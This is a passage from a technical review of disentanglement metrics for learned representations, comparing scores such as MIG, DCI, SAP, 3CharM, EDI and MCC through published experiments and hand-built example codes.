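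The reversed pairs are mostly models of similar quality, but those are the pairs that matter in practice, since nobody needs a metric to choose between a good model and a failed one. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a rank correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.81, which falls to about 0.5 among the top tenth of models on one score.

Failed models can also produce a good part of a correlation by themselves. Suppose both scores put the same fraction p of the models at the bottom, and are otherwise completely unrelated, both among the failures and among the rest. For a large number of models their rank correlation is then

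3p(1 − p).

If half the models fail, the correlation between the two scores is 0.75, even though the scores are independent among the models that failed and among those that didn't. If one method in six fails, the correlation is 0.42.

On Scream-dSprites, one of the three data sets where the scores agree strongly, some of the agreement is probably about which training method failed. Locatello and colleagues mention that the AnnealedVAE, which accounts for 300 of the 1,800 models, performed poorly there. The training method alone explains 90% of the variance in the beta-VAE score on that data set, compared with 31% on ordinary dSprites.

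The scores may also partly measure how much information a code contains. On the dSprites variants and to some degree on Shapes3D, models with higher scores also allowed better predictions of the factors, again except when scored by Modularity. On Cars3D and some other datasets, this relation was weak or absent. Locatello and colleagues say they cannot tell whether disentangled codes make prediction easier or whether the scores are just higher for codes that keep more information. If the scores do depend on the amount of information kept, two of them could agree because both fall when a model drops a factor, even if they treat merged and duplicated factors in opposite ways.

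### Two models of Shapes3D

Locatello and colleagues give an example of two good models whose scores are far apart, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D. Judging by eye from the latent traversals, they find the two about equally disentangled. They think the DIP-VAE-I may be slightly better, because one unit of the FactorVAE also changes the object's shape a little when it shouldn't.

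| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I on MIG but clearly lower on DCI disentanglement, even though these two metrics were among the most closely correlated pairs across all the models. A strong correlation between two metrics therefore does not guarantee that one can substitute for the other when comparing particular models.

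Both numbers make sense if the models have different faults. In the FactorVAE, three of the ten units are not perfectly disentangled, and two of them depend on both the object's size and its type. DCI's tree importances capture this sharing, but MIG's mutual information understates it. Even if it didn't, MIG would not directly penalise a shared unit.

The DIP-VAE-I may well have the opposite fault. Its training tends to keep all ten units active, but Shapes3D has only six factors. Suppose every unit follows exactly one factor and each of the four spare units copies a different factor. Four of the six gaps are then 0 and two are 1, so MIG is 2/6, or 0.33, while DCI disentanglement is a perfect 1. If all four spare units copied the same factor, MIG would be 5/6. No trained code is this clean, so the exact match with the reported 0.33 is no doubt partly luck, but the example shows that a code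 with no mixing at all can have a MIG of 0.33.

Locatello and colleagues note that similar pairs exist for other scores, and that one finds them by searching for models on which the scores disagree strongly. This pair therefore shows how large the disagreement can be, but not how common it is.

### Crossing every table with every aggregation

Two of the table-based scores can disagree because they use different factor-unit tables or different methods of aggregation, the step that reduces the table to a number. MIG and DCI disentanglement, for instance, differ in both.

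To separate the effect of the table from that of the aggregation, Locatello and colleagues computed every aggregation on every table, so that either can be changed while the other is held fixed. The three tables were the importances from gradient boosted trees (normally used for DCI), mutual information (normally used for MIG and the Modularity score), and the accuracy of a linear support vector machine on each single unit (normally used for SAP). They also included DCI completeness as an aggregation.

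| Held fixed | Compared | Rankings of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Table | MIG, SAP and DCI completeness | always strongly correlated |
| Table | MIG or SAP with DCI disentanglement | consistently less correlated |
| Table | Modularity score with the others | depends heavily on the table |
| Aggregation | The three tables | generally different, and dependent on the data set |

The first two rows match the definitions, since MIG, SAP and completeness all test compactness. MIG and SAP aggregate a table by taking the same gap, except that MIG divides it by the factor's entropy, so they are almost guaranteed to agree when they share a table. Once the tables are the same, the rankings show the difference between compactness and modularity.

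MIG ranks models more like DCI disentanglement than like SAP, although MIG and SAP share an aggregation. This result looks rather accidental, because it comes from SAP's table, which is built with a support vector machine. Locatello and colleagues found that this table has a long tail, with many middling entries where the other two tables have values near zero. They suspect that the tail comes from chance correlations and from problems in fitting a separate threshold for every unit and factor. With so many spurious entries, the gap between the best and second-best unit reflects the estimation method as much as the code.

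They also compared the tables directly. They treated each table as a network of links between factors and units, deleted links weaker than a threshold, and recorded which factors were still connected through a shared unit. Gradually raising the threshold shows the order in which the factors separate. Those that stay connected longest are the most entangled.

Which factors appear most entangled in a model can depend on the table used. In the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, the most entangled pair appeared to be the object's colour and size when measured by tree importances, but the viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information. On dSprites and Color-dSprites, some factors appeared most entangled whichever table was used. On the other data sets the tables differed considerably, even on Scream-dSprites, where the complete scores agreed strongly.

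The aggregations of MIG and SAP were less sensitive to a change of table than those of DCI disentanglement and the Modularity score. Locatello and colleagues still recommend the DCI aggregation, with either tree importances or mutual information and ideally with both. They point out that the applications they know of in fairness, abstract reasoning and generalisation rely on each unit encoding only one factor, which a compactness score does not check. They advise using both tables because the DCI aggregation is sensitive to the choice between them. If a model ranks highly with tree importances and poorly with mutual information, its rank mainly reflects the estimator.

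The experiment also suggests why the scores often agree. Locatello and colleagues report that their models tended to learn one-to-one or many-to-many relations between factors and units, and less often spread one factor cleanly over many units. Compactness and modularity scores agree on the first two kinds of code, and disagree only on codes with one fault but not the other, such as the duplicated and merged codes. The strong correlations are therefore partly a result of using variational autoencoders with ten units. The same scores would disagree more on models from a training method that often duplicated factors.

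### Tuning with one score and judging with another

Locatello and colleagues tested whether choosing settings by one score also gives good results on another. A researcher might reasonably care only about this and not about rank correlations.

1. Draw a random score, data set and seed.
2. Among the models with that seed, find the method and regularisation strength with the highest score.
3. Train with these settings from another seed, or on another data set, and compare the result with a randomly chosen model.
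4. Count a success if the chosen settings do at least as well as the random model.

They had already trained all the models, so in practice they could look up the results in step 3. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times for each of four conditions.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

A coin toss would succeed 50% of the time, or slightly more here because ties count as successes. When the score and the data set both stay the same, selection beats a coin toss by 31.9 percentage points, though the choice still fails with a new seed in nearly one trial out of five. The advantage falls to 12.1 points if the researcher judges the result by a different score, and to 9.6 if the data set changes instead. When both change, the advantage is 2.7 points, which is of no practical use.

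The 2019 version of the experiment, which lacked the robustness score and the MPI3D data set, gave similar results: 80.7% for the same data set and the same score, 62.6% for the same data set and a different score, 59.3% for a different data set and the same score, and 54.9% when both differed. So the general picture does not depend on including them.

The 62.1% is an average over all pairs of scores, including those with the Modularity score and the robustness score, which correlate poorly with the rest. Someone who tunes with MIG would presumably do better than this average when reporting DCI disentanglement on dSprites, and worse when reporting the Modularity score. The figure also applies to choosing settings, not to choosing among trained models. A researcher with labels could score each trained model and keep the best one, which would avoid the loss from retraining with a new seed but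 not the loss from switching to a new score.

### Six models of a robotic arm

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, reached a harsher conclusion from a much smaller experiment. For a NeurIPS competition, they trained six methods with 20 units each on the rendered images of MPI3D and computed five scores.

| Method | DCI | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | Robustness |
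|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.392 | 0.458 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.646 |
| FactorVAE | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.577 |
| beta-VAE | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.517 |
| InfoVAE | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.514 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.385 | 0.587 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.358 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.359 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.340 |

The FactorVAE score ranks the methods in almost the reverse order of the robustness score, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Its rank correlations with the other three scores are also negative. The rank correlation between MIG and DCI is only 0.06, although they were one of the closest pairs in the larger study.

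Abdi and colleagues also inspected the traversals and concluded that no model had learned a truly disentangled code. DIP-VAE-II came last on four of the five scores, yet its traversals looked promising and it had about twice as many active units as the other models. The team concluded from these inconsistencies that the five metrics were inadequate for evaluating disentanglement.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The DCI scores all lie between 0.359 and 0.392, and in the larger study a change of seed often mattered more than a change of method, so a second run could easily produce a different order. Abdi and colleagues say that their search for good settings was insufficient and that the competition's eight-hour training limit was too short. Visual inspection is also a weak standard, for the reasons Kim and Mnih gave.

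DIP-VAE-II has the lowest MIG and SAP in the table but nearly the highest FactorVAE score. These results may be less inconsistent than they look, because more active units give a model more opportunities to spread a factor over several of them, which lowers MIG and SAP but barely changes the FactorVAE score. Kumar and colleagues had observed a similar pattern with DIP-VAE-I on dSprites.

Abdi and colleagues ranked the methods by dividing each score by the highest value any method achieved on it and adding up the results, which put the β-TCVAE first with 4.706 out of 5. But adding up scores that disagree doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the score with the widest spread has the most influence on the total. Here, the robustness score varies much more between methods than the others do, so it dominates the sum. Without it, the β-TCVAE falls to fifth, and DIP-VAE-I moves from fifth to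 first by a tiny margin.

### Codes with a thousand units

All of the models so far have 10 or 20 units. Cao and colleagues studied the much larger codes of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. Many such methods also push apart the codes of different images, but Cao and colleagues concentrated on methods that don't, especially BYOL. These networks usually need around 1,000 units to train well, and they have no decoder, so one cannot inspect them with ordinary latent traversals.

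Cao and colleagues regard agreement between the scores as the main reason to trust them, because disentanglement has no accepted definition. They found that the scores no longer agreed on SmallNORB once they added BYOL to the comparison. The values below are percentages. The last row keeps only the two least mixed units for each factor, and the last column is a new score, MED.

| Code on SmallNORB | beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP | MED |
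|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, 10 units | 84.5 | 60.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| DIP-VAE-II, 10 units | 85.2 | 58.4 | 32.3 | 25.5 | 14.4 | 24.4 |
| BYOL, 1,000 units | 97.0 | 81.0 | 51.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| BYOL, two units per factor | 86.7 | 65.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 25.7 |

The full BYOL code ranks first among all the models on the beta-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement, but below every variational autoencoder on MIG and SAP. Cao and colleagues argue that both groups of scores are biased. A classifier has more chances to find something useful among 1,000 units, while it is harder for a single unit to stand out from 999 others.

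However, the comparison is flawed because the low MIG and SAP scores describe a different code from the one with the high scores. For MIG and SAP, Cao and colleagues first used principal component analysis to reduce the BYOL code to ten numbers, the size of the other codes. They computed the other scores on the original 1,000 units. Principal components are weighted sums of units, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that forming them can destroy or create disentanglement. The difficulty of standing out among 999 other units also can't explain the low scores, because the reduced code had only ten numbers.

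The breakdown is also less general than the SmallNORB results suggest, since SmallNORB is the only one of the five data sets where the scores clearly split. On dSprites and CelebA (a set of celebrity photographs), BYOL ranks first or second on all five older scores. On Shapes3D, it ranks near the bottom on all five. Results on Cars3D are mixed, with BYOL first on the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement but in the middle on MIG.

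The better evidence that size matters comes from a network with random weights, where no principal component analysis complicates the comparison. On dSprites, an untrained network with 1,000 units had a beta-VAE score of 82.7%, a FactorVAE score of 61.4% and a DCI disentanglement of 19.8%. The trained DIP-VAE-II, with ten units, had 81.5%, 58.6% and 12.3%. DIP-VAE-II was the weakest of the trained autoencoders by all three scores, but a useful metric should still place it above an untrained network. Among 1,000 random units, a few will by chance respond mostly to one factor, and those few can raise the code's scores.

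MED (mutual information based entropy disentanglement) is meant to remove this bias. It takes a table of mutual information, divides each factor's entries by their sum, and applies the aggregation of DCI disentanglement. Apart from the division, it is one of the combinations that Locatello and colleagues recommended two years earlier. It correctly scores DIP-VAE-II (14.7%) above the untrained network (3.8%). It also took under 20 seconds to score a BYOL code on Cars3D, while DCI with boosted trees took more than 14 hours.

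Exact mutual information is not biased by the number of units, as Cao and colleagues say, but estimates from 20 bins are, because they give even a noise unit a little spurious information. With 10,000 examples, the usual approximation gives about 0.04 bits per unit for a position in dSprites. Over 1,000 noise units this adds up to more than 40 bits, compared with at most 5 bits in a unit that encodes the position perfectly. By the same approximation, a code with one perfect unit for each dSprites factor and 995 noise units would have a MED of about 20%. MED may therefore be too low for large codes, for which the older scores are too high. Cao and colleagues found that MED matched what they saw in traversals of small variational autoencoders, but they could not test the large codes in the same way.

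The last two rows of the SmallNORB table show how much the scores depend on the factor-unit table. Reducing the BYOL code to two units per factor raises MED from 7.7% to 25.7%. Some of this rise is automatic, because Cao and colleagues selected the units by their MED values. The same change lowers DCI disentanglement from 51.0% to 13.6%, although both scores use the same aggregation. Cao and colleagues explain that the trees, left with only a few units, have to use units that mainly encode other factors to predict the difficult factors. Those units then count as mixed, although they have not changed.

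## What the scores give on codes built by hand

A trained model usually has several faults at once, so researchers can seldom tell from a low score which fault caused it. They therefore also test the scores on codes they write by hand, where they know exactly how each unit depends on each factor. The five small codes are tests of this kind, and the published tests work the same way with more factors and units.

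### The five codes in one table

The table lists the values worked out in the section on each score. With two factors, guessing gives 0.5 on the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The values in the forest rows hold when the importances for each factor sum to 1.

| Score | One-to-one | Duplicated | Merged | Rotated | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
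| MIG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAP with R² | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement, lasso | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement, forest | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| DCI completeness, forest | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness, lasso | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

MIG measures compactness and the Modularity score measures modularity. The duplicated and merged codes each have only one of these properties, so the two scores must rank them in opposite orders. Over the five codes, the rank correlation between the two scores is exactly 0. SAP, like MIG, is higher for the merged code, while the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement are higher for the duplicated one.

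On the rotated code, informativeness must disagree with the other scores, because the code keeps all the information but no unit encodes a single factor. Scores on the dropped code range from 0 to 1, mostly because the metrics follow different conventions. MIG counts the missing factor as a zero, the Modularity score leaves out the idle unit, and a random forest assigns the missing factor to a unit that carries no information about it.

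SAP with R² is the only score in the table that equals 1 for the one-to-one code and is lower for every other code. However, relabelling the factors' values lowers the one-to-one code's score from 1 to 0.

### Two requirements for a score

In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke require a score to be high for every code that has the property the score is meant to measure, and low for every code that lacks it. They treat the beta-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement as measures of modularity, and SAP and MIG as measures of compactness, then look for counterexamples.

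| Score | Code | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE score | Three units, each copying one of two factors at random | 0.997 | too high |
| FactorVAE score | Three units, each a weighted sum of all three factors | 1 | too high |
| DCI disentanglement | Eleven units, each with importance 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each other factor | 0.60 | too low |
| DCI disentanglement | One unit with importances 1 and 0, another with 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.96 | too high |
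| SAP | Each unit is the 15th power of its factor | 0.32 | too low |
| SAP | Units f1, f2 and f1²⁵ + f2²⁵ | 0.98 | too high |

The first two cases work because these scores require only a difference between factors. In the beta-VAE case, each factor has its own pair of units that sometimes copy it, and fixing the factor lowers the average differences in that pair. In the FactorVAE case, the first unit is 0.5·f1 + 0.4·f2 + 0.5·f3, so f1 and f3 each account for 38% of its variance. The vote still assigns this unit to f1, because f1 accounts for only about 24% of the variance of each of the other two units.

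The cases against DCI are weaker. In the case with eleven units, each unit gives a fifth of its importance to the wrong factors. If that fifth went to a single wrong factor, disentanglement would be 0.79. DCI therefore penalises a unit more for giving a little importance to every wrong factor than for giving the same total to one, and Sepliarskaia and colleagues would do the opposite. A definition that allows each unit at most one factor does not determine which is worse. In the other case, the code has almost lost the second factor, which the informativeness score is meant to detect.

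The last SAP value looks slightly wrong. If the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, the squared correlations give 0.90, which is still high for a code that spreads each factor over two units.

According to Sepliarskaia and colleagues, only MIG meets both requirements. It meets the first only if "compact" also means that the unit holds all the information about its factor. Without that condition, a code whose two units record only whether f1 and f2 are at least 2 is compact, but its MIG is 0.5.

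MIG can fail the second requirement too. Suppose three yes-or-no factors, f1, f2 and f3, are independent. Units 2 and 3 copy f2 and f3, while unit 1 takes four values that record f1 and whether f2 and f3 differ. Unit 1 has no mutual information with f2 alone or f3 alone, so MIG is 1. But changing f2 changes both unit 1 and unit 2, which MIG should penalise.

### Two factors, three units and 3CharM

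A longer version of this work, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, includes an example in which the scores disagree with one another. It has two factors, each with an entropy of 1 bit. Unit 1 has ε bits of information about f1, unit 3 has ε bits about f2, and unit 2 has ε₁ bits about each. Then

MIG = |ε − ε₁| and DCI disentanglement = ε / (ε + ε₁).

| ε | ε₁ | MIG | DCI disentanglement | 3CharM |
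|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

MIG is the same in the first two rows, although the first code has two nearly clean units and the second has one unit that merges both factors. In the last row, DCI disentanglement is high for a code that has lost nearly everything. (The paper's own table gives a DCI of about 0 and a MIG of about 0.5 when ε and ε₁ are both near 1. Its formulas give 0.5 and 0.)

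The paper also claims that the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are perfect for all values of ε and ε₁. This is true if units 1 and 3 are coarse, so that fixing the factor keeps the unit constant. If they are noisy, unit 2 can vary least whichever factor is fixed, and the FactorVAE score falls to 50%.

The last column is the paper's own proposal, 3CharM, which is meant to cover modularity, compactness and informativeness in one number.

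1. For each unit, find the factor with which it has the most mutual information, and subtract the unit's second-highest entry.
2. For each factor, take the largest of these gaps among the units that chose it, or 0 if no unit did.
3. Add up the results and divide by the sum of the factors' entropies.

3CharM depends on one good unit per factor, and the rest of the code doesn't affect the score. It therefore stays at 0.9 in the third row, where unit 2 merges both factors almost completely. The underlying definition allows this because it requires only that *some* subset of the units be modular, compact and informative. The duplicated code is disentangled under that definition, and it scores 1.

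The paper claims to prove that 3CharM meets both requirements, but the proof considers one factor at a time. The code with the four-valued unit gets a 3CharM of 1, although unit 1 depends on all three factors. 3CharM also divides by the total entropy, so omitting a low-entropy factor lowers the score only slightly. An otherwise perfect code for dSprites that omitted shape would still score 0.92.

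### Changing one property at a time

Carbonneau and colleagues started from perfect codes and damaged them gradually to measure how quickly each score goes wrong as a code gets worse, which a single counterexample can't show. They sorted the scores into three families: intervention-based (such as the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores), predictor-based (such as DCI and SAP) and information-based (such as MIG, the Modularity score and 3CharM, which they call DCIMIG). Most of the tests use eight independent, uniform factors, 20,000 examples and 100 random seeds.

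The first test replaces a growing share α of each unit with noise, z = (1 − α)·v + α·n, where v is the factor and n is the noise. Explicitness should fall as α grows, while modularity and compactness should stay high until almost only noise is left. DCI and the intervention-based scores roughly followed this pattern. The information-based scores fell early because noise pushes examples into neighbouring bins. Lasso-based disentanglement and completeness were still above 0.3 for pure noise because the lasso keeps a few accidental weights, which then count as structure in the scores.

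The second test mixes each factor into a neighbouring unit, so that at α = 0.5 every unit is an even blend of two factors. The beta-VAE score stayed perfect throughout. This is possible here, but not with the two-factor rotated code, because each of the eight factors affects its own pair of units. The gap scores reached 0 at the even blend, so they could not distinguish it from a code in which every unit mixes all eight factors. With equal importances, DCI disentanglement is 0.67 for the blend and 0 for the full mixture.

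Explicitness is imperfect at exactly α = 0.5, although Carbonneau and colleagues describe it as perfect throughout this test. With an even number of factors arranged in a ring, the blend at α = 0.5 loses the alternating sum v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − … − v₈, so a linear probe can explain at most seven eighths of each factor's variance.

The third test keeps the code modular but uses several units per factor, always with eight units in total.

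| Code | MIG | SAP | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | 3CharM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four angles, each as sine and cosine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Four factors, two copies each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Two factors, four copies each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Only the forest-based score distinguishes two copies from four. The lasso put all its weight on one copy, so its completeness score was perfect. That score is the upper end of the range for the duplicated code in the combined table.

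The remaining tests make the relation between factor and unit nonlinear, leave some factors out of the metric's input, and reduce the sample size. A steep curve lowered SAP and lasso informativeness, as expected. It also lowered the information-based scores, because bins of equal width put most examples into the middle few. When the metrics were computed with only some of the eight factors, the Modularity score and MIG-sup fell although the code had not changed. Units that encode the omitted factors can't be distinguished from noise in these scores, and neither score had a step for removing such units. Most scores needed about 1,000 examples for a fair estimate.

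The review recommends reporting modularity, compactness and explicitness separately for each factor, and repeating the measurement to give its spread. Even with 10,000 examples, DCI and the FactorVAE score can be off by about 0.03, so smaller differences between two models mean little. The review considers DCI with a carefully tuned random forest the best all-round choice, although it was by far the slowest. That recommendation is based on tests of codes with few units. Eastwood and colleagues found that a random forest gave thousands of raw pixels a disentanglement score of 0.84, and none of the review's tests would have revealed this.

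### One unit for two factors

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, make two objections to most of the scores. They object that a score can choose the same unit to represent several factors, and that scores which compare single units with single factors miss information that several units carry only jointly, as in the example with the four-valued unit.

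A hypothetical dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles illustrates the first defect. Unit 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. Unit 2 is noise. Suppose unit 2 then improves and predicts only shape, with 70% accuracy.

| Score | Unit 2 is noise | Unit 2 follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
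| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 0.24 |
| Single-neuron classification | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Mahon and colleagues consider the second code clearly better and count the lower values as errors. They include DCI among the scores that fall, but it falls only when disentanglement and completeness are averaged. The disentanglement score by itself rises when the importances are computed from mutual information. MIG and SAP fall because two units now encode shape, and a compactness score should fall in that case. Whether the drop in MIG and SAP is an error depends on which property the score should measure.

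Their fix matches factors to units one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information. *Single-neuron classification* (SNC) then measures how accurately each factor's matched unit predicts it, rescaled as (a − r)/(1 − r), where a is the accuracy and r is chance accuracy. To address the second defect, *neuron knockout* (NK) trains one neural network on all units and another on all units except the matched one, and measures the drop in accuracy. In the example with the four-valued unit, units 1 and 3 together determine f2, so removing unit 2 does not reduce accuracy. The same holds for f3, and NK is 1/3, whereas MIG, 3CharM and SNC are all 1.

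Mahon and colleagues also looked for these defects in trained models. On all three of their data sets, they found models where the usual method matched two factors to the same unit. For beta-VAEs on Shapes3D, a network that used all the units was 99.8% accurate, the matched units alone had an SNC of 19.9%, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 8.0 points. They conclude that the models spread information over several units in nonlinear combinations. The numbers fit this, but plain copies of a unit would also make it dispensable, and a rotation would also make single units poor predictors.

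As further support, they left one combination of shape and size out of training and tested whether a classifier could recognise it afterwards. Over six methods and three data sets, accuracy on this task correlated at 0.85 with SNC, 0.72 with NK and 0.57 with MIG. Nearly every model did no better than guessing on two of the data sets, so much of the correlation comes from the third, Shapes3D. On Shapes3D, the correlation is only slightly higher for SNC (0.85) than for DCI completeness (0.82), with only six methods to compare.

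They acknowledge that a code meeting their standard, with each factor stored in exactly one unit, loses a factor when its unit fails. The redundant information that NK penalises also makes a network tolerant of damage.

### Exclusivity

Like Hsu and colleagues, Julka and colleagues object to gaps, which ignore all but the two highest entries, and to estimates from bins. Their *exclusivity disentanglement index* (EDI) replaces both. Each entry becomes the unit's mutual information with a factor as a share of what the whole code knows about that factor,

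R(u; f) = I(u; f) / I(all units; f),

and a small neural network estimates the information without bins. Exclusivity is the largest entry minus the root mean square of the others. Applied to a unit across the factors it measures modularity, and applied to a factor across the units it measures compactness. A third score, explicitness, is I(all units; f) divided by the factor's entropy.

The division explains why EDI's modularity and compactness were much steadier under noise than MIG. If a single unit holds a noisy copy of a factor, it still holds all the information the code has about that factor, so R is 1. But the division also magnifies small amounts of information. Suppose a unit has 2 bits about f1 and 0.01 bits about f2, and no other unit has any information about f2. Both entries are then 1, so the unit gets a modularity of 0 even though almost all its information is about f1.

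Julka and colleagues scored eight codes that cover all combinations of high and low modularity, compactness and explicitness. When only explicitness was low, MIG fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while the compactness scores of EDI and DCI stayed at 0.99 or above. This is good evidence that MIG mixes compactness with explicitness.

Their evidence on modularity is less convincing. For a code with low modularity but high compactness and explicitness, EDI gave 0.43, DCI disentanglement 0.57, the FactorVAE score 0.67 and the Modularity score 0.75. They took the higher values as a sign of poor calibration. But the formulas give almost exactly these values (0.43, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.75) for a code with three factors and two units, in which one unit merges two factors and the other encodes only the third. If they used such a code, half of its units were perfectly modular, and the Modularity score of 0.75 is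 the average of 1 for that unit and 0.5 for the merged one.

The table below gives the newer scores for the five small codes, calculated from each score's definition. For the dropped code, EDI's entries for the missing factor are 0/0, which the table counts as 0.

| Score | One-to-one | Duplicated | Merged | Rotated | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CharM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SNC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
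| NK | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| EDI modularity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| EDI compactness | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

SNC for the merged code depends on how a tie is broken. It is 0.5 if the live unit is assigned to f1 and 0.13 if it is assigned to f2. NK is surprisingly high for the rotated code because predicting either factor takes both units, so removing one makes the prediction much worse. A unit that holds its factor alone also gives a high NK, so SNC is needed to tell the two cases apart.

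### Whether a failed case should disqualify a score

Researchers who propose a new metric usually argue that the old ones fail on some constructed code and should be dropped. This assumes that the constructed case matters in practice, and some cases clearly do. Kim and Mnih found a trained model that lost a factor and kept a perfect beta-VAE score, and Yamada and colleagues had to exclude models that merged all their factors. Other cases seem unlikely to occur. In the counterexample to the beta-VAE score, each unit switches between two factors at random, which the mean vector of a variational autoencoder cannot do because it is a fixed function of the image. Nobody has shown that training produces 15th powers either.

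Still, unlikely cases can become relevant when a new training method produces other kinds of code. A method that optimises a score directly would be especially likely to produce codes that score well without being disentangled.

The argument also assumes that the test is based on the right definition. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) write modularity as a logical formula in which each unit is a function of its own factor. They then turn the formula into a number by replacing equality with a distance and "for all" with a maximum or an average. One resulting score fixes a factor, varies the others and measures the variance of the factor's unit. A code gets a perfect score exactly when it satisfies the formula, so the choice of definition determines which codes score perfectly.

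A code that never changes satisfies Zhang and Sugiyama's definition of modularity, so their modularity scores give it full marks even though it is useless. They measure informativeness separately for this reason. MIG and DCI disentanglement give the same code 0. DCI would therefore fail as a measure of modularity by the first requirement of Sepliarskaia and colleagues, although few people would want it to give a constant code a high score. Zhang and Sugiyama's formula also fixes in advance which unit belongs to which factor. They count a code they call "misaligned" as not modular, presumably because its units are in the wrong order, while MIG and all three DCI scores give it 1.

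The guarantee covers only perfect scores. Two versions derived from the same definition gave an entangled code different scores, 0.96 when using the variance and 0.19 when using the largest distance.

Even when both assumptions hold, the conclusion follows only if a replacement metric does better on the cases that matter. On the five small codes, the FactorVAE score meets this condition as a replacement for the beta-VAE score, but MIG has no comparable replacement. 3CharM and EDI modularity penalize the merged code but give the duplicated code the maximum score, so a user who wants one unit per factor would be worse off with either of them alone than with MIG.

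## Codes that rotate or bend the factors

A rotated code loses no information, yet MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement can all be 0 for it. Researchers agree that it doesn't matter whether a model stores size in its first unit or its third, or in inches or centimetres. They disagree about larger changes, such as a unit that stores the cube of the size, or two units that each store a mixture of size and position. Some of these changes lower a given score and others don't affect it, but which ones do is usually left unstated.

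### Three standards of recovery

The rules are explicit in identifiability theorems, which concern when a method recovers the true factors. Joshi and colleagues describe three common standards that differ in the changes they allow.

- *Up to permutation and rescaling*: each unit is a multiple of a different factor, as in the code (−2·f2, 3·f1).
- *Up to an invertible curve per factor*: each unit is a smooth, invertible function of a different factor, as in (f1³, tanh f2).
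- *Up to an invertible linear map*: the code is A·f + b, where f is the vector of factors, b is a constant vector and A is any invertible matrix. Rotated codes are an example.

A code that meets the first standard also meets the other two. The second and third don't imply each other, since cubing is not linear and a rotation puts two factors into one unit. All three assume the code has as many units as there are factors. For larger codes, Joshi and colleagues look for a subset of the units that meets the standard and ignore the rest.

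The metric should match the theorem it is meant to check. If a theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, a metric that penalises rotation will give low scores to codes that satisfy the theorem. A metric that ignores rotation can't confirm recovery up to permutation and rescaling.

### MCC and R²

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the usual test of the strictest standard.

1. Compute the correlation between every unit and every factor, and drop the signs.
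2. Match each factor to a different unit so that the matched correlations have the highest possible sum.
3. Average the matched correlations.

For K factors,

MCC = (1/K) max Σₖ |Corr(fₖ, u_π(k))|,

where the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings π. Reordering the units, rescaling them or flipping their signs has no effect.

*R²*, as a metric for a whole code, tests the third standard. For each factor, one trains a linear probe on all the units and records the share of the factor's variance that it explains on new examples. The score is the average over the factors. (SAP also uses R², but for one unit at a time.) A code that scores 1 still scores 1 after an invertible linear map, so R² can't distinguish a rotated code from a one-to-one code.

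These two metrics dominate work on identifiability, as the count by Joshi and colleagues showed. None of the 62 papers they reviewed used MIG. MCC appeared in 61% of papers on nonlinear independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, and in 29% of papers on causal representation learning. Several papers used no standard metric and reported the training objective or a visual assessment instead.

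On the five small codes, the two metrics give the following values if an idle unit has a correlation of 0 with everything.

| Code | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Rotated | 0.71 | 1 |
| Dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 |

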